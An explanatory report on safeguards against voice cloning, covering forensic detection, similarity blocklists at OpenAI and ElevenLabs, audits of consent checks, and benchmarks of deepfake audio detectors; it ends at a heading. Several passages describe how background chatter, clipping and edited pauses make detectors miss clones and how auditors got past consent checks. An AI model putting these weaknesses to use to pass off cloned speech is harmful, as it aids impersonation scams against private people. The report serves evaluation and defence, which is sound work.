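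Even clones made from the same material sometimes got opposite verdicts, so an examiner who tests one clone of a suspect's voice learns little about how another would score.

In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) tested FORENSIA, a program used by forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie. FORENSIA relies on an older technique than E3FS3. The test set had one genuine and one cloned recording of each of 12 English-speaking public figures. The equal error rate was 6% when the program compared genuine recordings with each other and 20% when it compared genuine recordings with clones.

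The paper presents the increase as a loss of reliability, but its meaning depends on whether the researchers counted a clone and its original as a correct match, which they do not say. They also report a 20% error rate for clones compared with other clones, which makes sense only if two clones of one person count as a match. If the same rule applies throughout, the increase means that the clones resembled their originals less closely than genuine recordings did, and a perfect clone would have left the error rate at 6%. The increase also amounts to fewer than two of the 12 speakers.

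### Looking for the clone

Univaso and San Segundo recommend checking whether a recording is genuine before comparing voices. They tried two ways of doing this.

They trained a simple classifier on a standard summary of each recording's frequency content, using clips of eight public figures and clones made with one method. The classifier was right 98% of the time on further clips from the same collection. But it labeled 22 of the 24 recordings from the FORENSIA test as clones, including 11 of the 12 genuine ones.

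The other was a commercial detector from the company Hive, which they tested on the voice of a 66-year-old Argentinian man. They cloned his voice with three commercial services and sent some of the clips through WhatsApp. When a clone spoke a different sentence from the reference recording, as a forger would normally want, Hive gave an average probability of 0.86 that the clip was cloned. Thirteen of the 15 clips scored above 0.8, but Hive clearly missed the other two, which scored 0.12 and 0.19.

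Background chatter made the Hive detector fail. For one clone, Hive's estimated probability that the voice was cloned was close to 1 when the speech was 1,000 times as powerful as the chatter (a difference of 30 decibels), but dropped to 0.05 when the speech was 100 times as powerful. Music and white noise had little effect. Clipping, the distortion that occurs when a signal is too loud for the equipment, lowered the probability from 1.00 to 0.52 at a moderate level and to zero at a severe one.

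Hive never labelled a genuine recording a clone, so a positive result may be some evidence of cloning, although the test included only four genuine sentences from one man. A negative result on a noisy recording is very weak evidence that the voice is genuine. The case that Basu and colleagues imitated involved a call with people talking in the background, which is the kind of noise that made Hive miss the clone.

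A detector that returns only a probability is also hard to challenge in court. In *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues therefore looked for differences that a phonetician could explain to a jury. They used recordings of six American speakers, four from YouTube interviews and two from public speech collections, and generated more than 250 cloned sentences per speaker with ElevenLabs and Parrot AI. For each speaker, they built one statistical model of the real speech and another of the cloned speech, then measured how well various speech features separated the two.

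The best feature was the formants of the vowel in "foot". Formants are resonances that depend on the position of the tongue and lips. Their Cllr ranged from 0.21 to 0.44 across the six speakers, with equal error rates of 4% to 15%. Average pitch over a whole recording was nearly useless, with a Cllr between 0.86 and 0.97, and other features averaged over long stretches of speech did little better. The clones seem to copy the overall sound of a voice better than they copy individual vowels.

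The researchers picked the best vowels after looking at all of them, which tends to make results look better than they are, but the same vowel came out best for all six speakers. More seriously, the method also partly separated genuine recordings of the same person made in different sessions, with a Cllr of 0.51 to 0.71 for that vowel. Some of the difference between real and cloned speech may therefore come from the microphone or the room. The two speakers from the public collections, whose recordings were cleaner, had the weakest results.

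Using this test in a case would also require a model of the suspect's cloned speech. An examiner could build one by cloning the suspect's voice, but would not usually know which software the forger had used. Univaso and San Segundo's classifier shows how badly a test can fail on clones from an unfamiliar source.

Wormald and colleagues are working on the problem with 16 speakers from four varieties of English, including Yorkshire and Hong Kong English, and plan to combine phonetic analysis with software. Their design includes clones made from typed text and from another person's speech, but it uses ElevenLabs for both, so it will not show whether the features that identify one company's clones also identify another's.

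## Limits on voice similarity, tested as a speaker-verification problem

Forensic software compares voices in existing recordings. A company that sells synthetic speech can run the same comparison before releasing a voice and withhold any voice that fails. This similarity limit can be a blocklist, which stops speech too close to any protected voice, or an allowlist, which stops speech too far from an approved one.

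Either form is speaker verification with a different action at the end. The usual design has four steps:

1. The company computes a speaker embedding for each protected or approved voice and stores it.
2. The software computes an embedding of the new speech.
3. It calculates the similarity score between the new embedding and each stored one.
4. It compares the scores with a threshold. A blocklist stops the speech if any score is above the threshold, and an allowlist stops it if the score is below. Otherwise the software releases the speech.

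The similarity check can run on the reference recording, before the system makes a clone, or on the generated speech. Screening the recording takes only one check per voice, but it misses voices made without a recording, such as those designed from a text description. Either way, the check is separate software on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the model's weights does not get it. Some researchers therefore try to remove voices from the model itself.

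### OpenAI's check on approved voices

Companies rarely publish accuracy figures for similarity limits. OpenAI did in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that held spoken conversations in ChatGPT. During testing, the model occasionally began to speak in a voice like the user's. In one recording, it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short or inaudible messages, such as when the user coughed or was driving with the phone on hands-free.

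OpenAI trained the model to answer in preset voices that the company had created with voice actors. It also built a classifier that checked the voice while the model was speaking and cut off the audio if the voice did not match the chosen preset. OpenAI reported a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false.

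The classifier's precision of 0.96 depends on how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. If the testers used 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 without, the classifier would have caught all 1,000 deviations and raised about 42 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 went wrong, the classifier would rightly stop 100 of every 100,000 conversations and wrongly stop about 4,200, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI did not publish the mix or the number of test conversations, so nobody outside the company can work out the actual rate. It acknowledged that the classifier disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

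Checking continuously also raises the chance of a false alarm. If software checks a ten-minute conversation every ten seconds and wrongly flags the voice in 0.1% of checks, it will interrupt about 6% of normal conversations, assuming the errors are independent.

OpenAI launched a new generation of voice models in July 2026. For the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers tried impersonation and voice cloning with the surrounding safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that the models were "policy-compliant by default" in both areas, but not how many attempts the testers made. The card describes checks on what users and models say, which can interrupt a response or end the call, but does not mention a classifier that matches voices. The 2024 classifier may still be running in some form, but its published figures describe an older model.

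OpenAI also lets any API customer create voices from a text description, up to 100 per organization. Its guide tells developers not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that the voices "aren't guaranteed to be unique", but describes no check of the finished voice against real people's voices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) had argued that any broad release of synthetic voices should include a list that blocks voices "too similar to prominent figures". Copying someone's voice is much harder from a description than from a recording, and OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to approved customers. That may be why the guide asks for no more, but the company has not said so.

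### ElevenLabs' list of blocked public figures

ElevenLabs has the best-documented blocklist, which it calls "No-Go Voices". It introduced the list in a post on its preparations for the 2024 elections, promising to block imitations of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. By autumn 2024, the list covered "hundreds" of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*. The company now screens the recordings that customers upload for cloning, and its *Strengthening and protecting elections* says it expands the list as new election cycles begin.

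OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports a May 2024 test in which a British nonprofit tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six publicly available tools. Earlier that year, somebody had used ElevenLabs' software to imitate President Joe Biden during the New Hampshire primary. ElevenLabs blocked Biden and the other American and British politicians but generated voices for others in the group, who were all from the European Union. The blocked politicians came from the countries that the company had said its list would start with. Five refusals are too few to estimate how often the block fails.

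ElevenLabs has described its list of blocked voices in several posts and help pages, but none gives an accuracy figure. In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company, in a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, how many had succeeded and what success rate it would estimate. A useful answer would also include how many innocent customers the list turns away, which she did not ask.

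### Why a longer list blocks more innocent voices

Each name added to a blocklist is another chance for an innocent voice to match by accident. Let p be the false-match rate, the probability that the software wrongly matches a customer's voice to one particular name. The customer gets through only if the software avoids a false match with all N names on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that the list blocks the customer is

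P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A false-match rate of 0.1% would be respectable for a single comparison, but at that rate the software would block about 10% of innocent voices with a list of 100 names and about 63% with a list of 1,000. The table shows how much stricter the software must be as the list grows.

| Names on the list | False-match rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
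| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% |

To keep the share of blocked customers constant, a company must cut the false-match rate tenfold each time the list grows tenfold. With the same software, it can do this only by raising the threshold, which lets through more clones of the people on the list. Adding celebrities to a list therefore weakens the protection of the politicians already on it, unless the company accepts more false alarms.

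Real comparisons are not independent. A man who sounds like one senator probably sounds like several others, so his false matches overlap and the list blocks fewer people than the formula gives. If the overlap were complete, a list of 1,000 would block only 0.1% of innocent voices, so the true figure lies between that and 63%. But the list would block the same people each time, those whose voices happen to be typical of it.

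ElevenLabs has not published its false-match rate. If the rate were 0.1% and the list had 300 names, the formula predicts that the check would block 26% of innocent customers. A company that sells voice cloning would hardly tolerate that, so ElevenLabs probably uses a much stricter threshold or sends matches to human reviewers.

An allowlist avoids this problem because it compares each recording with one voice, no matter how many customers the company has. It works only when somebody has approved a voice in advance, as OpenAI did with its presets.

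### Eleven speaker models against listeners

Even a well-tuned threshold limits only a machine's score. To test how closely such scores match human hearing, Tang and Groh ran eleven publicly available speech models on the VIPBench pairs, which listeners had already judged. Six of the models were trained on recordings labeled with the speaker's identity, four were trained on unlabeled speech, and the last was Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model.

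For each pair, Tang and Groh compared the model's similarity score with the share of listeners who answered "same". No model could predict those shares perfectly, because listeners disagree and a different group would have given slightly different answers. To estimate the best result a model could achieve, they split the listeners at random into two halves and measured how well one half's answers predicted the other's. They estimated that 70.5% of the variation between pairs was stable and the rest was chance. The best model, resemblyzer, explained 43% of the variation, or 61% of the stable part.

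| Model | Equal error rate, real voices | Equal error rate, clones | Share of explainable variation in listeners' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| resemblyzer | 12.0% | 15.2% | 61% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.6% | 4.6% | 59% |
| TitaNet | 1.6% | 3.0% | 58% |
| WeSpeaker | 1.5% | 3.5% | 56% |
| RawNet3 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 54% |
| x-vector | 11.1% | 16.0% | 51% |
| Four models trained on unlabeled speech | 26–32% | 32–37% | 30–37% |
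| Whisper | 37.5% | 43.1% | 7% |

Resemblyzer had a much higher error rate than ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet but predicted whom people hear slightly better, though that narrow lead could be due to the choice of speakers. A company that picks the model with the lowest error rate will get software that is better at telling who is speaking but may be no better at predicting whom people hear.

Listeners and speaker-verification models make different decisions on the same recordings. Most listeners answered "same" for 46 of the 400 pairs of real recordings from two different people. A model with an error rate of 1.6% accepts only about six of those pairs at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs at the same rate. A blocklist using this model and threshold would therefore miss at least 40 voices that most people mistook for someone else's.

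TitaNet makes the opposite mistake with clones. In the listening tests, most people heard somebody else in 104 of the 400 clones (26%). At its balanced threshold for clones, TitaNet rejects about 12 of the 400, so it would accept at least about 92 clones that most listeners did not hear as the protected speaker. Some of these majorities arose by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain most of so large a gap.

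A speaker-verification score is the right measure if the limit is meant to stop clones from passing a bank's automatic voice check. It is less well suited to keeping the public from being fooled, because it lets through some convincing clones and blocks some that would convince few people.

Choosing the threshold from listeners' judgments of real voices does not fully solve the problem. Tang and Groh used the 900 pairs of real recordings to fit a line that predicts listeners' answers from a model's score, then applied it to the 8,900 pairs that included a clone or a blend of two voices. For resemblyzer, this line explained 30% of the variation in listeners' answers, while a line fitted to the synthetic pairs explained 38%. All eleven models showed a similar loss of accuracy. At high scores, people answered "same" less often for synthetic voices than the line fitted to real voices predicted.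 A company that used real recordings to find the score at which most people hear one speaker would therefore probably set its threshold too low for clones, and block some that few listeners would accept as the same speaker.

The ranking of the speaker models may also depend on the cloning system. In Tang and Groh's small extra test with CosyVoice 2, the x-vector model had the highest correlation with listeners, though it was the weakest of the six models in the main test. The extra test had too few pairs to show which model is best, but its result gives a company little reason to rely on a single model to match human hearing.

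The models also matched listeners' judgments less closely for some groups of speakers. The main test covered five groups of Americans with different accents or ethnic backgrounds, and ten of the eleven models had their weakest match on the same group. Each group had only 20 speakers, so Tang and Groh did not test the difference statistically.

Two points favor the software. Resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the others on 73%, so one human reviewer would not obviously do better. Also, none of these models had been trained on listeners' judgments, and Tang and Groh recommend training new ones that are. Their first attempt, which reweighted the existing embeddings to fit listeners' answers, raised the highest correlation only from 0.66 to 0.68. A larger gain would probably require training a model on human judgments from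 the start.

### Lookalikes, impressionists and people on no list

Two strangers can sound nearly alike, and nobody owns a range of possible voices. David Greene, a former NPR host, sued Google in January 2026 because he thought the male host in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcasts, had his voice. Google replied that the voice came from a paid actor, according to the OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026). The law firm Vondran Legal reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in July, and the dispute is still undecided.

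Greene's complaint relies partly on a similarity score. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an unnamed forensic firm compared the two voices and gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had trained its model on his. On the firm's scale, any rating above zero means that the voices are similar, so 53% does not mean slightly better than even odds. The rating also leaves out typicality, or how many other speakers would score as high, which a court would need to know. If many male radio hosts would score 53% against the NotebookLM voice, the result is weak evidence that Google used Greene's. Even a very high score would show only that the voices are alike, which is consistent with both sides' accounts.

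A similarity score cannot show whether Google copied Greene's voice or licensed the voice of an actor who sounds like him, because that depends on whose recordings the company used and with whose permission. A blocklist with Greene's name on it could have prevented the copying in the first case, but in the second it might have stopped the actor from licensing his own voice.

When an impressionist imitates a politician, listeners may recognize the politician while a speaker model may still place the voice closer to the performer's own. A blocklist could then let the impression through, but lowering its similarity threshold might stop a comedian from cloning his own act. OpenAI and ElevenLabs report no tests with impressionists in their documents, so how often either happens is unknown.

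ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* says that the safeguard restricts clones that "approximate" prominent people, which covers more than exact copies, but it doesn't specify how similar a clone must be to be restricted. The page also says that the company is evaluating more voices to add and wants to work with industry partners.

Expanding the list could never cover everyone. The relatives whose voices scammers copy are private people, so they aren't on any company's list of public figures. If a company added a million private people and still wanted to turn away only 1% of innocent customers, its software could make just one false match in every 100 million comparisons. The company would also have to collect and store voice samples from all million people.

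OpenAI required living people to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness in Sora, its video generator. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company then strengthened its safeguards. Enforcing an opt-in rule through a similarity limit would mean comparing generated voices with recordings of everyone who has not agreed, and no company has recordings of all those people.

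ElevenLabs acknowledges on its *Safety* page that safeguards may sometimes "mistakenly block good actors or fail to catch malicious ones", so it uses several in case one fails. This is a reasonable design, but its strength depends on numbers that the company has not released. Two checks that each stop 90% of unwanted clones will together stop 99% only if their failures are independent. The blocklist does not stop clones of private people, who depend entirely on the other checks.

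## Consent checks, as found in audits of cloning services

Of those other checks, the consent check matters most to private people. Some services ask the customer to promise that they have the speaker's permission, and others ask for a recording of the speaker giving it. The best-known test of these checks is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American consumer organization Consumer Reports published in March 2025.

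### Six services and one employee's voice

Consumer Reports chose six companies that offered free or low-cost voice cloning and differed in how they guarded against misuse. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice on each service using publicly available audio. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which some companies did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

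The researchers easily made a clone on four of the six services. Brookman (2025), the organization's director of technology policy, told a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that these four had no "technical mechanisms" to ensure that the speaker had consented, or to limit customers to cloning their own voice. A technical mechanism here means a test that the software runs and that a customer can fail. The four services instead had the customer tick a box or make a similar declaration. This may stop a customer who had not thought about permission, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later, but it does not stop a scammer who is willing to lie.

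| Service | Evidence of consent in the 2025 audit | Needed to open an account and clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration by the customer | More than a name and email |
| Lovo | Declaration by the customer | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Declaration by the customer | Name, email or both |
| Speechify | Declaration by the customer | Name, email or both |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email or both |
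| Resemble AI | Speech recorded on the spot | More than a name and email |

Descript and Resemble AI did better, but neither company's consent check was secure. Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's, although the resulting clone was not "compelling", and noted that a customer could also defeat Descript's (IT Brew, 2025). Neither service could reliably tell a person speaking into a microphone from a reproduction of that person's voice. NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective" and rated none of the others as highly.

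A service can confirm consent without being able to trace its customers, or the reverse. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement but nothing that would identify the customer. ElevenLabs took the customer's word on consent but charged a fee, which Biometric Update put at $5. That is too little to deter a scammer, but the payment gives investigators a record to trace. Consumer Reports recommended that companies both confirm consent, for instance with a unique script, and collect credit card details.

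### What the services have changed since

Consumer Reports' results are now 21 months old, but people still cite them as if they were current. Consumer Reports (2026) repeated them in a January letter on a Washington State bill. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that Senator Hassan relied on them in April when she wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, also cites a 2024 investigation in which the news outlet Proof found few safeguards at eight cloning services.

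ElevenLabs now lets customers make professional clones, which are slower to create but more faithful than instant ones, of only their own voice. Anyone else whose voice is cloned this way must create and verify the clone on their own account and then share it, according to the software company Fora Soft, which cites ElevenLabs' help center. For instant clones, which come with the $6-a-month plan, customers still only have to confirm that they have permission. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that ElevenLabs' safety policy makes the user responsible for obtaining consent but doesn't specify how the company confirms it. The stricter check therefore applies to the product that a scammer needs less, since listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues usually accepted instant clones as the real speaker.

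Before the audit, Resemble AI had a written rule that customers must record a consent line in the same voice they clone, as its chief executive, Ahmed (2024), told the Senate. The audit instead tested what the software would accept.

Speechify is the only one of the six that outsiders have publicly tested again. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes tests of Speechify Studio, the company's product for voiceover work. Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read but did not check that the recording matched it. A customer could also skip the script by uploading a file. Studio then required only a ticked box and a typed name, and accepted any name.

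The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone speak the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. The complaint is an advocacy document asking regulators to act against Speechify, so its legal conclusions represent only one side. Its factual claims are easier to trust because anyone with a subscription could have repeated the tests.

### Five kinds of check

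Services could ask for five kinds of evidence, listed here from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The customer made a promise | Whether the speaker knows anything about it |
| Name and email | The customer typed a name | Whether the name is real, and whether that person agreed |
| Fixed spoken statement | Somebody recorded the right words | Whether the recording is old or synthetic, and whose voice it is |
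| Fresh phrase, compared with the voice to be cloned | The recording dates from after the request, and its voice resembles the sample | Whether a person spoke it live, and that person's legal identity |
| Review of identity documents | Somebody holds papers in a particular name | Whether the voice belongs to the person named |

Companies combine these checks. Microsoft has customers of its personal voice service submit a recorded consent statement along with the speaker's and company's names, which ties the permission to one customer. OpenAI uses a set phrase, so a recording of it could be reused, but OpenAI also compares the recorded voice with the sample.

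A fixed consent statement is weak because anyone can know the words in advance. A phrase the service has just made up avoids this problem, since nobody has an old recording of it. This worked well as long as the only way to get a recording of the phrase was to have the speaker say it.

Identity documents come last in the table because forging them is difficult and risky, but they don't test the voice. A fraudster could show his own valid passport and upload somebody else's speech. Documents are most useful when the service also compares the voice, because then a named person is accountable for a matching recording. The Consumer Federation of America argues that such checks are cheap and widely available, though its source on the price is a company that sells them.

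None of the five establishes what the speaker agreed to. A voice actor might consent to narrate one audiobook, but the service would then let the customer make the cloned voice say anything. As a separate safeguard, Consumer Reports recommended software that blocks phrases common in scams. In the Consumer Federation of America's tests, Speechify Studio read out every scam script the testers entered, including a grandchild's plea for bail money.

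### Speechify's move from asserted to verified consent

Until September 2026, a developer who cloned a voice through Speechify's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the service) sent the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the replacement:

1. The developer sends Speechify the speaker's full name and receives a phrase. The phrase works once, only for that customer, and expires soon.
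2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer records it.
3. The developer sends this recording along with the sample of the voice to be cloned.
4. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase. It also compares the speaker with the voice in the sample.
5. If the words or the voices do not match, or if the recording is unusable, Speechify refuses to make the clone. Otherwise it makes the clone and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

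The new version dates from 13 September, and Speechify switched off the old route for every customer ten days later, although it normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes. It explained the short notice by calling unverified cloning "a safety liability, not just an old shape". The change did not affect voices that customers had already cloned, so a voice cloned on the basis of a typed name still works.

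The change came about seven weeks after the Consumer Federation of America's complaint, so outside pressure is a plausible cause, but Speechify does not mention the complaint. The new rule applies to the API, whereas the complaint was about Studio, so the rule does not necessarily fix the problem in Studio.

Unless the service checks that the voice reading the consent phrase matches the uploaded sample, a customer could upload a stranger's speech and read the phrase himself. The check therefore rejects permission relayed by someone else, as Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* states.

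This comparison is another use of speaker verification. Speechify has not published its error rates, but a model as accurate as the best ones that Tang and Groh tested would reject nearly everyone who read the phrase in the wrong voice. It would also accept nearly all consent recordings made with a clone, because a clone is made to match the speaker's voice.

### Hugging Face's consent gate

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing AI models, published an open design for a "voice consent gate" in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), along with code that developers can copy.

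For each request, a language model writes two new sentences. In one, the speaker gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is an everyday remark, about the weather or coffee for example, which adds the variety of vowels and consonants a good clone needs. The speaker reads both into a microphone. If speech-recognition software finds that the words match the text, the system makes the clone from that recording.

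The best idea in Hugging Face's demonstration is to use one recording for both consent and cloning, so the voice that gives consent is always the voice that is cloned. Speechify has to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, and will sometimes be wrong. The drawback of Hugging Face's approach is that the clone relies on a single short clip. Hugging Face also describes a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of other files, such as recordings already online, but a developer who chose it would need to compare voices.

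Hugging Face recommends accepting only microphone recordings, so that nobody can upload an edited file. Consumer Reports got past a similar requirement at Resemble AI, so this restriction guarantees little by itself. Hugging Face acknowledges that its consent gate is "not foolproof", because a person could generate the consent phrase with another speech system. It suggests checking where the audio came from as future work.

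A consent check that relies on a recorded voice can be no better than the service's ability to tell live speech from synthetic speech, and detectors are far from perfect at that. Anyone who can fake a convincing consent recording already has a working clone of that voice, so they lose little if the service turns them away. The check matters more for people who have no other tool, or who would act on impulse but won't take extra trouble. How many of them it stops depends on how easily they can find a service without a check, or a downloadable model whose check they can remove.

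### Who bears the cost

Strict consent checks are hardest on some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. Hugging Face lists people who have lost the ability to speak among the main beneficiaries of cloning. They may have hours of old recordings but cannot read out a new phrase, and a rule like Speechify's doesn't let a relative consent for them. Estates have the same problem, because heirs may own the rights to a dead actor's voice but the actor cannot record the phrase.

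For speakers who cannot record a fresh phrase, reviewing documents would be a better check, even though it doesn't test the voice. A doctor's letter or a will can show who is entitled to decide. A company would have to pay staff to read the documents, and a fraudster could submit forged ones.

Dubbing studios face a smaller burden. Each contracted actor must also read a consent phrase, which takes only a few minutes but is hard to schedule for a cast of fifty. Researchers would be unable to run some studies at all, because few of the public figures whose voices Tang and Groh cloned would have recorded a consent phrase for an experiment.

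Speechify's check may also reject honest customers with strong accents or disordered speech, because it depends on a correct transcription and software tends to transcribe such speech less accurately. A refused speaker can read a new phrase, but someone whose speech the software consistently transcribes incorrectly will fail each time.

Weak checks also harm people who never signed up for a cloning service. Visar Berisha, a dean at Arizona State University, told IT Brew that he expects individual consumers to end up having to protect themselves, because he sees little interest in new policy.

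### How much misuse the checks stop

An audit like Consumer Reports' needs only one unauthorized clone to prove that a consent check fails, but it is much worse at proving that a check works. If a service lets through one unauthorized attempt in four, a tester who tries ten times still has about a 6% chance of being refused every time. Consumer Reports also tested only one person's voice. Because testers pose as impostors, they learn little about honest customers whom a service wrongly refuses.

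Even a perfect test of the sign-up process would not show how many people attempt to clone a voice without permission. Only the companies have data on that. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many such attempts it had detected, and how many of those it caught before making the clone. The answers would help but would cover only the attempts that somebody noticed. If a company caught 900 attempts in time and 100 afterwards, it could report a success rate of 90%, but if another 1,000 went unnoticed, the true rate would be 45%.

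Refusing an attempt also does not necessarily prevent a clone. Someone Speechify turns away can try a service that requires only a ticked box. If the clone is made there, Speechify's records would still show a successful refusal.

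## Detectors and watermarks under test

Consent checks do nothing about clones that already exist, which detectors and watermarks are meant to expose. A detector needs no help from the clone's maker, but a watermark can be found only if the maker's software added one.

### How engineers train a detector

Most current detectors have two parts. The first is a large network, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, that has already learned the patterns of human speech from huge collections of recordings. It turns each 20 milliseconds or so of audio into a list of numbers. The second is a smaller classifier that turns those lists into one score for the clip. Engineers train the detector on many clips labeled human or synthetic until its scores separate the two. They also add noise, compression and filtering to some clips so that the detector does not depend on clean audio.

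The standard test for detectors is ASVspoof, a series of research competitions that began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which 53 teams entered. The training set had 18,797 human clips and 163,560 synthetic ones from eight generation methods. The larger test set used 16 other methods, because a detector that recognizes only the generators it trained on is of little use. Teams that could start from a pretrained speech network like wav2vec 2.0 did much better than teams restricted to the competition's own data. Most of the leading entries also combined the scores of several detectors.

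### What detectors pick up

A detector's score doesn't show what in the audio produced it. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) built three detectors on the same pre-trained network, with equal error rates of 4.0% to 5.3% on ASVspoof 5. For 100 clips, they calculated how much each moment of audio pushed the score towards "human" or "synthetic". Three researchers then labeled the moments that affected the score most.

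The detectors relied on different cues. One relied mainly on silence and background sound, and treated an unusually clean pause as a sign of synthesis. Another responded to brief glitches in speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants. The third responded to missing frequencies and to word endings without natural echo. All three tended to treat a natural breath as evidence of a human speaker. Barrington's listeners also listened for breathing, so a clone with convincing breaths may mislead both people and software.

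To check these findings, the team made every pause in the test set look to the detectors like a typical human pause. The detector that relied on silence then accepted 99.99% of the synthetic clips as human at its old threshold. Its equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, because it could still rank synthetic clips below human ones even though nearly all the scores had moved to the same side of the threshold. The equal error rate alone would not have revealed this failure.

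All three detectors gave high synthetic scores to heavily compressed recordings of real people, such as those in old mobile-phone formats. Reducing the volume difference between loud and quiet passages, as broadcasters routinely do, at least doubled the share of real speech that each detector wrongly flagged.

### Benchmark scores and harder recordings

Commercial detectors make very few errors on ASVspoof 5. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran their company's detector on ten public test sets totaling 5.6 million clips. Its equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 0.14%, compared with 2.59% for the best entry in the competition. They also quote scores between 0.38% and 0.79% for four rival products on ASVspoof 5 data.

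The same detector had an equal error rate of 11.05% on ML-ITW, a collection of clips from seven social media platforms. At its normal setting it caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real clips. It caught 97% of the Spanish fakes, 82.5% of the English ones and 23% of the Russian ones, although there were only 44 Russian fakes.

Academic detectors did much worse. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on clips of 180 public figures speaking 14 languages. Their equal error rates ranged from 40% to 50%, and random guessing would give 50%. One of these detectors had an equal error rate of 0.15% on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof. Retraining the same design on other data helped, but the best version still had an error rate of 27.65%.

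Some ML-ITW clips may have the wrong label, because Li and colleagues did not make the fakes themselves. They labeled a clip synthetic if the video included a disclosure or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, and they discarded doubtful cases. When Selvarajan's detector missed a clip labeled synthetic, it usually rated the clip as almost certainly real. Either excellent fakes or mislabeled real speech would produce that pattern. But a great many labels would have to be wrong to explain error rates near 50%.

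In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating the fakes for their competition themselves. They used ten current systems, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Qwen3-TTS, and added music, echo, compression and other changes to both real and synthetic speech. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for a widely used detector trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. The team that won the practice round had an error rate of 1.27% in that round and 5.67% in the final, which had more languages, other generators and heavier processing.

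Newer fakes only partly explain why detectors' scores fall. Wang and colleagues tested four of the top five ASVspoof 5 entries on clips from older ASVspoof competitions and from the web. Error rates rose from 3.3–4.3% to more than 10%, with one exception. The older clips came from earlier generators, so the detectors had apparently learned features of one data set that did not carry over to others.

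| Detector | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Selvarajan and colleagues' product | 0.14% (ASVspoof 5) | 11.05% (ML-ITW) |
| Academic detector tested by Li and colleagues | 0.15% (ASVspoof 2019) | 49.40% (ML-ITW) |
| Winner of the RADAR practice round | 1.27% (practice round) | 5.67% (final) |
| Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | 3.3–4.3% (ASVspoof 5) | 6.9–14.7% (celebrity clips from the web) |

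One open-source generator from 2022 is harder to detect than many newer ones. It was the hardest method in ASVspoof 5 for entries that used pre-trained networks, and it accounts for nearly half of the fakes that Selvarajan's detector missed there. It also dominated the confident errors that Staněk and colleagues examined. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), a detector had an error rate of 3.6% overall, 0.5% on the easiest method and 7.7% on this one. A detector's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against the tool a scammer uses.

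Detectors also struggle when only part of a recording is synthetic. In one test set, Selvarajan's detector caught 99.97% of fully synthetic clips, 65% of clips that were a quarter to a half synthetic, and 4% of clips that were less than a tenth synthetic. The detector classifies each file as a whole, so the real speech outweighs a short insertion. This is a serious problem if someone has changed one word in a recorded statement, but it matters little for a scam call in which all the speech is cloned.

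### Phone lines and loudspeakers

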